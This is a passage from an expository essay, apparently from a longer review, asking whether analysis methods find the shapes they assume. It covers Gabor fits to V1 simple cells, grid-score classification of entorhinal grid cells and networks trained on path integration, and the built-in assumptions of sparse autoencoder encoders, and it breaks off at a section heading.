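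The most influential evidence for the full two-dimensional function came from cats. Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987), in *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, tested 36 simple cells with drifting gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), using a 16 × 16 array of orientations and stripe widths for each cell. Jones and Palmer (1987) then fitted Gabor functions separately to these responses and to maps of the receptive fields. The errors were small and unstructured, and the two fits gave similar values for most parameters. This agreement is better evidence than a good fit alone, because a wrong formula could fit both sets of data with inconsistent parameters. Jones and Palmer also concluded that an optimal sampling strategy had evolved. The fits support this less directly, since a cell could have a Gabor-shaped field for reasons unrelated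 to Daugman's compromise.

### What researchers built on the form

The linear receptive field was the standard model of early vision until the 1990s, and the Gabor function became its usual formula in V1. Carandini and colleagues credit the linear model with bringing together neuroscience and image processing. It also gave researchers a way to decide which findings were surprising, namely those it did not predict.

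Two Gabors can model a complex cell. Suppose a grating with phase ψ produces a response of A cos ψ in one filter and A sin ψ in a second filter whose stripes are shifted by 90°. The *energy model* squares the two responses and adds them:

A² cos² ψ + A² sin² ψ = A²

Like a complex cell's response, the total depends on the stripes' orientation and width, through A, but not on their position.

Gratings became a standard stimulus partly because they vary in exactly the properties the formula describes: orientation, frequency and phase. *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987) compared how efficiently different Gabor-like codes represent natural scenes, nine years before sparse coding learned similar filters. Engineers used banks of Gabor filters to find edges and classify textures, and Daugman used them to identify people by their irises.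 Many models of object recognition also start with Gabor filters. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* feeds the outputs of Gabor filters at 256 × 256 positions into a learning network, and *Object recognition in primates* uses 16 kinds of filter at each of four scales. Even if such a model performs well, it is weak evidence that V1 contains Gabors, because the modellers chose the filters in advance.

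### Cells and images that suit the form

Carandini and colleagues note a circularity in the definition of simple cells. If a cell counts as simple only when its map predicts its responses, researchers must reclassify a cell as complex whenever its map fails to predict them, so the model of simple cells could never fail.

In practice, researchers apply the definition less strictly, and the model does partly fail. A simple cell's map predicts its preferred orientation and stripe width very well but overestimates how strongly the cell responds to other orientations and widths. Adding a threshold corrects much of this error. In one study, researchers showed ferrets 500 photographs and predicted the responses of one simple cell from a Gabor fitted by eye. The correlation was 0.73, so the Gabor accounted for about 53% of the variance, but this was the best-predicted cell in the study.

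The analysis can also favour a familiar form. One method for studying complex cells looks for patterns whose variance, rather than average, is unusual in the images that precede a spike. In cats it usually finds two Gabor-like patterns about 90° apart in phase, as the energy model predicts. Carandini and colleagues consider this not entirely surprising, because the method detects squared terms and the energy model is made of them. But for some cells in monkeys, the method found additional patterns, including ones that suppressed firing.

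Researchers also choose which cells to keep. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* compared a model's learned receptive fields with those of 25 simple cells from cats and 93 from monkeys. It excluded model fields with a Gabor fitting error above 40%, so the comparison cannot show how often the model learns fields that Gabor functions fit poorly. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, reanalysed recordings of 392 neurons in monkey V1, of which an earlier study had kept 207 for their visual responses. They used 37 neurons to design a network and tested it on all the other 355. The noise-corrected correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.556, but was 0.69 for neurons that fired more than five times a second. An analyst who had studied only these more active neurons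 would have overestimated how well V1 is understood.

Olshausen and Field made one estimate that accounted for both the selection of cells and the weakness of the predictions. They thought researchers had missed 50–60% of V1 neurons because these fire too rarely for a searching electrode to find them. They based this partly on energy use, which suggests an average rate of about 1 spike per second or less in primate cortex, while many studies report higher rates even without a stimulus. Olshausen illustrates the bias with an exponential distribution of firing rates. If the mean is 1 spike per second and the electrode finds only cells above that rate, it will miss 63% of all cells, and the ones it finds will average 2 spikes per second.

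Another 5–10% of cells have electrical signals too small to detect, and 5–10% seem not to respond to visual stimuli. Allowing for overlap, Olshausen and Field assumed that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of cells. Models explained 30–40% of the variance in these cells' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two figures gives 12–16%, which leaves about 85% of V1's function unexplained.

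This number is only a rough guide, because it counts every unsampled cell as completely unexplained, although some may be ordinary simple cells that fire rarely. But noise alone doesn't account for the poor predictions. Carandini and colleagues report that even after correction for noise, a model combining orientation and stripe width explained only about 40% of the variance.

### Gabors against networks on the same neurons

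*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) tested several models on the same recordings. Two awake monkeys kept their eyes on a point while images appeared for 60 milliseconds each. The 7,250 images were 1,450 greyscale photographs and four artificial textures made from each one. The crudest textures preserved only very local statistics of the photograph, and the most elaborate looked quite natural. A 32-channel probe recorded from all layers of the cortex. Of 262 neurons with enough repeated trials, the researchers kept the 166 for which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance in spike counts.

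They fitted each model to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. Their score was the fraction of *explainable* variance that the model explained:

1 − (mean squared error − σₙ²) / (total variance − σₙ²)

where σₙ² is the variance between repeats of the same image. For example, if the total variance is 4 and the noise variance is 3, a model with a mean squared error of 3.5 scores 0.5, although its ordinary R² is only 0.125. The correction matters here because the image accounted for only 28.5% of the variance in the average neuron.

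| Model | What it uses to predict a neuron | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single filter | One filter of any shape, followed by an exponential | 16.3% |
| Gabor filter bank | A weighted sum of Gabor responses and their energies, at many positions | 45.6% |
| Network trained on the neurons | Three layers of learned filters, shared by all neurons | 49.8% |
| Network trained to recognise objects | The fifth layer of an existing network, VGG-19 | 51.6% |

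All the differences were statistically significant. Cadena and colleagues conclude that researchers need to revise the view of V1 as a bank of Gabor filters, because the best predictions required several nonlinear steps. But the Gabor bank reached 88% of the best network's score, and the largest improvement in the table is from a single filter to the bank.

The Gabor bank's score does not mean that each neuron computes a Gabor function. The model uses Gabors as a basis rather than as a parametric form, and a weighted sum of many Gabors can look nothing like a Gabor. The bank contained 72 pairs of filters, covering three sizes, three frequencies and eight orientations, with 5,545 adjustable weights per neuron. The single-filter model is a closer test of the simple-cell account, since its filter could have become a Gabor if that had improved the fit. It explained only 16.3%, but it cannot represent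 complex cells. A single energy pair per neuron would have been a fairer test for those.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers fitted the networks. They penalised VGG-19's readout weights so that each neuron would draw on only a few of the network's features. Without these penalties, VGG-19 scored 33%, well below the Gabor bank. With a more restrictive arrangement of the weights, it scored 45.5%, almost the same as the bank. These choices are legitimate, since the researchers tuned them without using the test data, but they changed VGG-19's score by more than the difference in score between Gabors and networks.

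Cadena and colleagues showed Gabor patches to their fitted network to classify each model neuron as more simple or more complex. Neither this classification nor the sharpness of orientation tuning predicted how much the networks outperformed the bank, so whatever the bank leaves out seems to be common to many cells. One candidate is *divisive normalisation*, in which the activity of neighbouring neurons scales a cell's response up or down.

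Networks trained on the crudest textures, which look more like noise than photographs, predicted V1 responses to photographs about as well as networks trained on photographs. This suggests that natural images are not the only stimuli that can reveal what V1 does, although even these textures are far more varied than gratings.

Other filters can improve on Gabors more clearly. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared networks whose first stage used Gabors with networks whose first stage used more varied shapes from sparse coding. The networks with varied shapes predicted monkey V1 responses much better, especially for neurons that earlier experiments had found to prefer complex patterns. How much a Gabor bank misses therefore depends partly on which neurons the researchers include.

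### Letting a fitted network choose the image

Researchers can use a network that predicts a neuron's responses to search for the image that excites the neuron most. They start with an arbitrary image, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the predicted response, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase that response. The final image could be an artefact of the network, so they then show it to the animal while recording from the same neuron.

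Walker and colleagues (2019) did this in mice. Many of the images that V1 neurons preferred did not look like Gabors and contained complex features common in natural scenes. The preferred images drove the neurons more strongly than control images did, which is direct evidence that Gabors are not the best stimulus for these cells.

A single preferred image does not show which changes the neuron tolerates. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) therefore synthesised 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible, while each kept at least 85% of the predicted response to the best image. To predict the responses, they recorded from mice viewing 5,100 photographs and trained networks on the recordings overnight. The predictions had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 across 33,714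 neurons. The next day they showed the synthesised images to the same mice.

Ding and colleagues first ran the method on simulated cells, a check called *model recovery*. It returned nearly identical Gabors for simulated simple cells and Gabors with different phases for simulated complex cells. Some mouse neurons gave similar results. But in many others, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*.

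In the animals, the 20 images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the predicted 85%. Similarity to the best image does not by itself explain these responses. Random alterations of that image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and natural patches 63%, although the researchers had chosen both to be closer to the best image in pixel values than the varied images were.

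They tested the two-part description by building new images from it. Images that combined a fixed part with random pieces of texture produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images made entirely of texture produced 31%. Blanking the variable part of the best image reduced the response to 33%, and blanking the fixed part reduced it to 74%. So a neuron's response depends on both parts, but more on the variable one.

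In most neurons the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. When Ding and colleagues put gratings inside and outside the outlines of birds, their network predicted that 99.1% of mouse neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. Most simulated simple cells responded most to an image with a single grating. This suggests that the neurons help separate objects from their surroundings, although the comparison uses predicted responses.

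The two-part receptive field is also a form that the analysts chose. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the field into one fixed and one variable part is a simple hypothesis. The alternatives they tested, such as two variable parts or two overlapping ones, reproduced the original images less well, which strengthens the hypothesis. Even so, the median mouse neuron scored 0.65 on their index of invariance, between 0.53 for simulated simple cells and 0.87 for complex ones. The neurons vary continuously, so "bipartite" is probably better as a description of many of them than as a new class of cell. The finding is also from mice, and the results from monkeys may differ.

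### Gabors and curves in artificial networks

Interpretability researchers adopted much of this approach. The first layer of many image-recognition networks contains filters that look like Gabor functions, and researchers describe them in the terms neuroscientists use for V1. They apply similar methods to later layers, where the features are less familiar.

The best-known example is a family of units in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues call *curve detectors*. Each unit responds to curves at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. To measure the units' tuning curves, they rotated images that strongly activated one unit. As the images turned, that unit's activity gradually fell and the activity of the unit for the next orientation rose. Olah and colleagues also tested the units on artificial curves, and found weak responses to straight lines and sharp corners.

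These tests resemble the ones that made Gabors convincing. An experimenter who suspects that a unit detects curves shows it curves, or rotates images that it already responded to. Neither test would reveal a second, unrelated kind of image that also activates the unit. Olah and colleagues admit that they cannot exclude rare cases of this kind.

They also had evidence that physiologists usually lack. They looked at the images that activated a unit at different strengths, and traced how the weights combine simpler features from earlier layers into a curve. They then set weights by hand to implement the same procedure, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. This is stronger evidence for curve detection than a smooth tuning curve, because it shows that the proposed steps can produce the responses.

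The same network contains features that people did not expect from V1 research. *High-low frequency detectors* respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. Ding and colleagues point out that these units closely resemble the bipartite neurons they describe. Here a form found in an artificial network helped researchers interpret brain recordings, the reverse of what happened with Gabors.

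### Is a Gabor still a good summary?

Defenders of the Gabor function can accept most of these results. They can say that it was always a summary of the spatial layout of simple cells' receptive fields, and that any summary leaves things out. Carandini and colleagues include a version of this defence, in which the nonlinear effects in simple cells change how strongly the cells respond but have not been shown to change what they respond to.

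The Gabor function can also explain results it was not fitted to. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* found that the preferred orientation of neurons shifts when the stripes of a grating become wider or narrower. A Gabor function whose envelope is tilted relative to its stripes shows the same shift, so a few parameters account for a pattern that separate tuning curves for each stripe width would only record.

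But this defence applies to one Gabor per cell, and the good predictions for natural images came from a bank with thousands of weights per neuron, so researchers cannot claim both that simplicity and that accuracy for the same model. The defence also does not cover the mouse neurons that prefer textures and boundaries, because a Gabor wrongly describes what they respond to.

A better objection from the Gabor's defenders is that replacing it with a network nobody understands exchanges one unknown for another, and that a network that predicts V1 well can still contain units tuned differently from V1's neurons. Cadena and colleagues concede that their best models lack a concise description. But a network is much easier to study than the cortex it predicts. Ding and colleagues used theirs to screen 41 million pieces of photographs, more than any animal could have viewed, and then tested what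 they had learned in living mice. There may also be less left to understand than the number of weights suggests. In the VGG-19 model, 20 of the 256 learned features in the chosen layer carried an average of 82% of the readout weight for a neuron, so explaining one neuron would mean working out what about 20 features respond to.

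## Does sorting by a familiar shape hide the other cells? Grid cells

Researchers still count a neuron in visual cortex as a visual neuron that needs explaining when a Gabor function fits it badly. But in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that helps animals navigate, they define cell types by the striking activity patterns of some cells, and a neuron that matches none of these patterns gets no type. For example, Sanguinetti-Scheck and Brecht (2020), in *Home, head direction stability, and grid cell distortion*, recorded 500 cells in the medial entorhinal cortex and neighbouring parasubiculum of rats. They classed 90 as head direction cells, 35 as grid cells and 50 as both, and put the other 325 in a category called "Rest".

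Critics think sorting cells by a familiar shape hides much of what the region does. Defenders can point out that the striking cells led to some of the most successful theories in neuroscience.

### Grid cells and the grid score

In 2005 Hafting and colleagues reported cells that fire at many places in an arena, with each place having six nearest neighbours at equal distances. These *grid cells* come in groups called modules. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) models an ideal grid cell as a sum of three plane waves, which are sets of parallel stripes. Up to a constant, the cell's rate is

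f(x) = Σⱼ cos[kⱼ · (x − φ)], with j = 1, 2, 3

Here x is the animal's position, kⱼ sets the direction and spacing of each set of stripes, and φ shifts the whole pattern. The three directions are 60° apart. The cells of one module have the same three kⱼ and differ only in φ.

Real cells are less regular, so researchers measure how hexagonal they are with a *grid score*. Ying, Keinath and colleagues (2022), in *Disruption of the grid cell network in a mouse model*, calculate it as follows:

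1. Divide the arena into small squares, divide the number of spikes in each square by the time the animal spent there, and smooth the resulting map.
2. Shift a copy of the map by every possible distance and direction, and calculate how well it correlates with the original each time. For a grid cell, this gives a central peak with six others around it.
3. Cut out the ring that contains the six outer peaks, rotate it, and correlate it with the unrotated ring.
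4. Take the lower of the correlations at 60° and 120°, and subtract the highest of those at 30°, 90° and 150°.

A hexagon matches itself after a turn of 60° or 120°, but not after a turn of 30°, 90° or 150°. Suppose a cell's correlations are 0.6 at 60° and 120°, 0.1 at 90°, and −0.2 at 30° and 150°. Its score is 0.5, which is 0.6 minus the highest of the other three correlations. Some researchers subtract averages instead, which would give the same cell a score of 0.7.

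To set a threshold, Ying and colleagues shifted each cell's spikes by at least 30 seconds relative to the animal's path. This preserves the timing of the spikes relative to one another but breaks their connection with position. They did this 50 times per cell and took the 99th percentile of all the resulting scores, which was 0.54. Of 4,524 cells, 287 counted as grid cells, whereas about 45 would have passed if no cell's firing had depended on position. Sanguinetti-Scheck and Brecht used nearly the same formula with a fixed cut-off of 0.42, and also required the cell's firing to carry significant information about position. The cell with a score of 0.5 could therefore count as a grid cell in the second study but not in the first.

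The shuffling tests only whether a cell's firing pattern has more hexagonal symmetry than expected by chance. A cell that fires reliably in one corner of the arena will fail this test, even though its firing clearly depends on position.

### What the hexagonal pattern explained

The hexagonal pattern was useful because it suggested that grid cells support *path integration*, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why a shared lattice makes this easier. If each cell fired at only one place, the active cell and the animal's movement would determine which cell should fire next, but the brain would need a cell for every place. Cells with several randomly placed fields could distinguish more places, but the active cell and the movement would no longer determine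 which cell should fire next. In a grid module, if one field of cell B lies a step north of a field of cell A, then every field of A has a field of B a step north of it, so the same rule for updating the activity works everywhere.

Theorists had already proposed circuits that could apply such a rule. In a *continuous attractor network*, connections between cells maintain a bump of activity, and cells tuned to both position and direction of movement push the bump along. Recordings later revealed cells with both kinds of tuning, and connections estimated from spike timing match the shifted pattern required in the models. Experiments also support grid cells' role in path integration. When researchers removed a type of glutamate receptor from the region in mice, grid cells lost their pattern while other spatial cells kept theirs, and the mice became worse at path integration. This is good evidence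 that the grid cell category matters for behaviour, and researchers could hardly have designed the experiment without that category.

The models also led researchers to examine whole modules. A module's pattern repeats in two directions, so its activity should form a torus, the doughnut surface that also appeared in networks trained on modular addition. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded over 100 grid cells per module on average and found a torus. A torus in an animal exploring an arena adds little by itself, because any group of cells with the same hexagonal lattice would produce it. Other findings are harder to explain by tuning alone. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, list experiments confirming the attractor models' prediction that relationships between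 cells persist across environments and during sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports a torus in mice that could move in only one dimension, because they ran on a wheel with their heads fixed.

These results favour some kind of attractor but do not identify its circuit. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* simulated attractors with different geometries and found similar grid scores and spacings. *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* (Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that brain rhythms are key to whether the torus appears, so its presence may not depend on the circuit's connections alone.

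### Classifying cells by what predicts their firing

Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, tried to classify cells without specifying a shape. They used recordings of 794 cells from 14 mice searching for food in open arenas. For each cell, they tested which of four variables helped predict its spikes: position, head direction, running speed, and the phase of the theta rhythm, an oscillation of roughly 6–10 cycles per second.

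They divided position into 400 bins, head direction into 18, speed into 10 and theta phase into 18. Each bin has its own weight, and the predicted firing rate at any moment is

r = exp(w_position + w_direction + w_speed + w_theta)

where each w is the weight of the bin that the animal currently occupies. The 446 weights are free to take any pattern, so a cell can have one field, six fields or an irregular patch. They called this a linear–nonlinear model, because it adds up the weights and then applies an exponential.

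Hardcastle and colleagues chose the variables by starting with the one that gave the highest likelihood on held-out data. They then added variables one at a time, as long as each significantly improved the predictions. For comparison, they classified the same cells by the conventional scores for grid, border, head direction and speed cells. The threshold for each score was the 99th percentile of shuffled data, which was 0.57 for grid cells.

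| Cells whose firing depended on | Conventional scores | Predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of position, direction and speed | 332 (42%) | 561 (71%) |
| More than one of them | 54 (7%) | 292 (37%) |

With theta phase included, the model classified 617 cells, 334 of which had passed none of the conventional thresholds. These included cells with a few irregular fields, cells with two preferred head directions, and cells that fired less as the animal ran faster. Of the 421 cells that depended on position, 307 were neither grid nor border cells. At least 80% of border, head direction and speed cells depended on more than one variable, so those names are accurate but usually incomplete. The figure for grid cells was 42%.

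The model did not classify 49 of the 332 cells that the scores had classified, and these had less stable tuning. Part of its advantage comes from an easier test, since a cell's firing can depend on position in many ways but must form a hexagonal pattern for the cell to count as a grid cell. Hardcastle and colleagues call their method unbiased, which is too strong, because they chose the four variables, the bins and the exponential. A cell that responded to another variable, such as reward, could still go unclassified.

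The result matters for attractor theory because many attractor models need every cell in a network to have the same tuning shape. Among cells that depended on the same variables, Hardcastle and colleagues found clusters of similarly shaped curves in only 4 of 32 comparisons. A uniform group of grid cells might still do the path integration and pass its output to the other cells. But cells in this region have many connections in both directions, so the irregular cells would probably disturb the uniform ones.

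### Are the other cells just noisy?

Irregular cells have firing patterns that recur from animal to animal, which counts against dismissing them as mostly unreliable. Researchers predicted the firing map of each of 620 cells from 12 mice, using a weighted sum of cells in other mice. They fitted the weights on 20% of the positions in the arena and tested them on the remaining 80%. The irregular cells were as predictable as the grid cells. The test is somewhat lenient, because the maps were smooth and most of the test positions were close to fitted ones.

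The same researchers then used artificial networks trained on path integration, instead of other mice, to predict the cells. The best network predicted them almost as well as other mice did, while a model consisting mainly of grid-like units predicted most irregular cells poorly. The researchers also removed units from two of the best networks, counting any unit with a grid score above 0.3 as a grid unit. Performance fell by no more than 1–4%, and with strict thresholds, removing grid units had about the same effect as removing the same number of irregular ones. With looser thresholds, which kind mattered more depended on the network. These removals show that path integration can rely on irregular units, but they don't show that it does so in mice.

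Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the good predictions have a simpler cause. A weighted sum can fit more patterns when the units it draws on vary in more independent ways. They measured this variety by the *participation ratio*, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. The ratio is 2 for two components with equal variance, but only about 1.2 if their variances are 9 and 1. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse cells better. Schaeffer and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It makes the match between networks and mice weaker evidence that the two work alike, but it does not affect the comparison between mice, which needs no artificial network.

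### Differences among the grid cells themselves

Sorting cells by shape can also make the chosen cells look more alike than they are. In the usual model, every cell in a module has the same spacing and orientation, and any differences are measurement error. A reanalysis of Gardner and colleagues' recordings tested this by splitting each recording into random halves. If the differences were only error, a cell should differ from itself across the halves as much as it differs from other cells in the module. In one module of 168 cells, over 95% of the cells that met the inclusion criteria differed more in orientation from other cells than from themselves. Across eight modules, the figure was 80%.

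The differences are small, a few degrees and a few centimetres for most cells, but they may be useful. If the lattices were identical, every cell in a module would repeat its firing at the same intervals, and adding more cells would not help to tell the repeated places apart. In simulations, realistic variation broke the repetition, and a simple decoder could locate the animal to within about 20 cm using 1,024 cells from one module. Attractor models can probably tolerate some variation, but the exact symmetry that makes them elegant is an idealisation.

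A cell's map can also change with the animal's movement. The model used by Hardcastle and colleagues cannot represent this, because adding weights inside an exponential means multiplying their effects. If running north doubles a cell's rate at one place, it must double it everywhere. Warton, Ganguli and Giocomo (2026), in *Gaussian Process Inference Reveals Non-separability of Position and Velocity Tuning*, tested this assumption on the grid cells that Gardner and colleagues had recorded. In a *separable* model, velocity only turns the whole map up or down:

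r(x, y, vₓ, v_y) = f(x, y) · g(vₓ, v_y)

They compared the separable model with a Gaussian process, which estimates the rate in one bin from the rates in nearby bins and allows a different map for each velocity. With 30 × 30 position bins and 5 × 5 velocity bins, the Gaussian process must estimate a rate for each of 22,500 combinations, while the separable model needs only 925 numbers, one for each position bin and each velocity bin.

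The result depended on how much of this space the rat had covered. In the longest session, 131 minutes, the rat visited over 90% of the combinations, and the Gaussian process predicted held-out bins better than the separable model for most cells. In the other three sessions, which lasted 36 to 52 minutes, the rats visited fewer than half, and the two models did about equally well or the separable one did slightly better. Warton and colleagues also used the rats' real paths to simulate cells whose maps did not change with velocity. The method could distinguish the real cells from the simulated ones only in the longest session. The shorter sessions are therefore weak evidence for separable tuning, but the positive result comes from one session with one rat.

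Tuning that does not separate can still be simple. Suppose a cell represents where the animal will be in a tenth of a second. When the animal runs at 20 cm/s, the cell's fields would shift by 2 cm, in a direction that depends on which way the animal is running. No product of a position map and a velocity map can describe this, but a single map of future position can. Warton and colleagues mention this kind of explanation, but some of their cells had individual fields that appeared or disappeared with velocity, which a shift would not produce.

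### Do grids emerge in trained networks?

Artificial networks seemed to offer independent evidence that grid cells exist for path integration. In 2018, Banino and colleagues trained a network to track its position from velocity signals and reported units resembling grid cells. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), found similar units, though their grids were often square. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, reported hexagonal grids in networks whose activity could not be negative and proposed a theory to explain them. If the task alone produces the hexagons, they would be a strong example of a familiar form appearing because the system needs it.

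Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often this happens. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but very few had even one unit with a grid score above 0.8. Whether grids appeared depended on what the experimenters trained the network to output. Grids did not appear when the outputs were coordinates, or when they were simulated place cells (which each respond most strongly at one location) whose activity fell off from the peak as a Gaussian. They appeared reliably only when the experimenters gave each place cell a ring of inhibition around its peak, and only for certain versions of this shape.

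The reason lies in the Fourier transform of the target. A Gaussian's transform is highest at frequency zero, so it favours no particular spacing. If one subtracts a second Gaussian that is twice as wide and half as high, then in one dimension the transform is proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

where σ is the width of the narrower Gaussian and k is the frequency. This is zero at k = 0 and highest near k = 0.96/σ, which corresponds to a wave that repeats every 6.5σ. The target thus favours waves of one spacing, and the requirement that activity be positive then favours combining them into hexagons. In the experiments, too, the width that the programmers chose determined the spacing of the grid. The networks also learned only one module, unlike real animals. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several fields of varying sizes, as real ones have, the networks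 tracked position equally well but the grids disappeared.

The search favored finding grids in one respect, because it concentrated on settings that earlier papers had used successfully. But the share of networks with grids depends on which settings the researchers included, so it does not measure the probability that evolution would find grids.

*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes and answers a reply from Sorscher and colleagues. Sorscher and colleagues treated the criticism as a complaint about fine-tuning and argued that the theory already predicted which settings would work. They also showed grids for target widths between 11 and 13 cm, and included code in which Gaussian targets gave square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that their complaint was about the choice of target, which has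 nothing to do with path integration. In networks as large as those in the reply, with target widths from 8 to 20 cm, the grids were still fragile. The square lattices came from a different design that randomly switched off half of the units during training. Switching off fewer units removed the lattices without harming path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that in earlier work by Sorscher's group, simple networks with no velocity input had developed grids from the same targets.

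The critics have the better case on the original claim, because training on path integration is not enough to produce hexagons. But path integration may still explain why the grid cells in a module are aligned. Dorrell and Whittington note that analyses without path integration produce two groups of hexagonal cells, rotated by 30° relative to each other, which nobody has observed in real modules. Adding path integration to the same targets aligns the cells.

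### Where the dispute stands

Dorrell and Whittington consider the need for tuned settings a minor problem, since the brain could simply have those settings. They take the unrealistic place cells more seriously. Their preferred account leaves place cells out and requires each movement Δx to have one matrix W that updates the activity g correctly from every position:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

They then searched for the best code for position that uses few neurons and only positive activity. They scored codes either linearly, so that the score keeps rising as the code further separates places that are already distinct, or nonlinearly, so that the score stops rising once the code separates two places enough.

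| Score | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, place cells were best in every case. The table suggests why earlier networks learned only one module, and leaving out path integration makes its role testable. However, the choice to require a matrix for each movement also favours waves, because waves are the patterns that a shift only rescales, as in modular addition. The account also does not produce cells tuned to both position and direction, which real circuits seem to use.

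A referee commenting on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* raised a more general objection. If researchers fix the biological constraints beforehand and grids then appear, the result supports the proposed function. If they already know the function, they can use the grids to find the constraints. Critics accuse researchers of attempting both at once in the network studies. If so, adjusting the constraints until grids appear provides little support for either the function or the constraints. The evidence from altered mice is more convincing because it does not depend on the choice of training target.

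Even a network with good grid units may not work as the attractor models do. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies of trained networks in which units with striped firing patterns tracked movement along separate directions, and the grid units combined their output. The networks could still integrate their path without the grid units. An analyst who selected units by grid score would have discarded the striped units that tracked the movement.

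## Can a method find structure it does not assume? Sparse autoencoders

Grid cell researchers decided in advance which shape to look for. Researchers who study language models often leave that choice to a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own list of features from a network's activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to Hebrew script. Some researchers hope for a complete list, which might let them check that a model never lies. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that this hope seems to presuppose that a network has one correct list of features and that the autoencoder can find it. Critics think that the features partly reflect the autoencoder's built-in assumptions about what a concept looks like, much as jPCA could return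 only rotations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The activations at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word, form a list of numbers x. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network can store more concepts than x has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its *encoder* turns x into a longer list z that is mostly zeros, and its *decoder* turns z back into an approximation of x:

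z = g(Wᵀx + b)

x̂ = Dz + d

Training sets the numbers in W, D, b and d, while g is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises the total, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

This loss is close to the one Olshausen and Field used for image patches. The penalty R(z) is often the sum of the entries of z. A sparse autoencoder computes the weights in a single pass through the encoder instead of searching for the best ones, as Olshausen and Field did. Some versions drop the penalty and fix the number of active features instead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 2,304 numbers at one layer of Google's model Gemma-2-2B as 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time, depending on the setting.

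The decoder adds up directions, so it represents each concept as a direction in activation space. The penalty favours explanations with few active concepts. The loss scores each token separately, so it has no term connecting a token to the ones before it.

### What each encoder can pick out

The common versions differ mainly in g. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, TopK also sets all but the k largest to zero, and JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Hindupur and colleagues show that these functions are, or contain, *projections*, which replace a list with the closest one in some allowed set. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1, 2, 0.5) into (3, 0, 2, 0.5), the closest list with no negative entries. TopK with k = 2 turns it into (3, 0, 2, 0), the closest list with no negative entries and at most two positive ones.

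The choice of activation function affects which inputs can activate a feature. A ReLU feature is active wherever w · x + b is positive, which is one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The same is true of JumpReLU. A TopK feature must also be among the k strongest, so the region where it is active can have a more complicated shape. TopK works best when concepts differ in angle and, because k is fixed, when they all need the same number of features.

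Hindupur and colleagues tested what happens when data break these assumptions. In their first experiment, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane, and some clusters were so close to the centre that no straight line could separate them from the rest. They measured F1, which is 1 only if a feature is active for every point in a cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 for an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 for an inner one. In a second experiment, five clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster occupied.

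They then designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose features respond to distance from learned points. The number of active features can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. On activations from the image model DINOv2, some of its features perfectly matched whole image classes, including French horns and petrol pumps. However, SpaDE assumes that concepts lie at a distance from one another, which suits the compact clusters in the artificial data. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general. The experiments are strong evidence that the encoder affects which concepts an analyst finds, but weaker evidence that the network itself uses the concepts SpaDE finds.

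### One circle that reads as eight concepts

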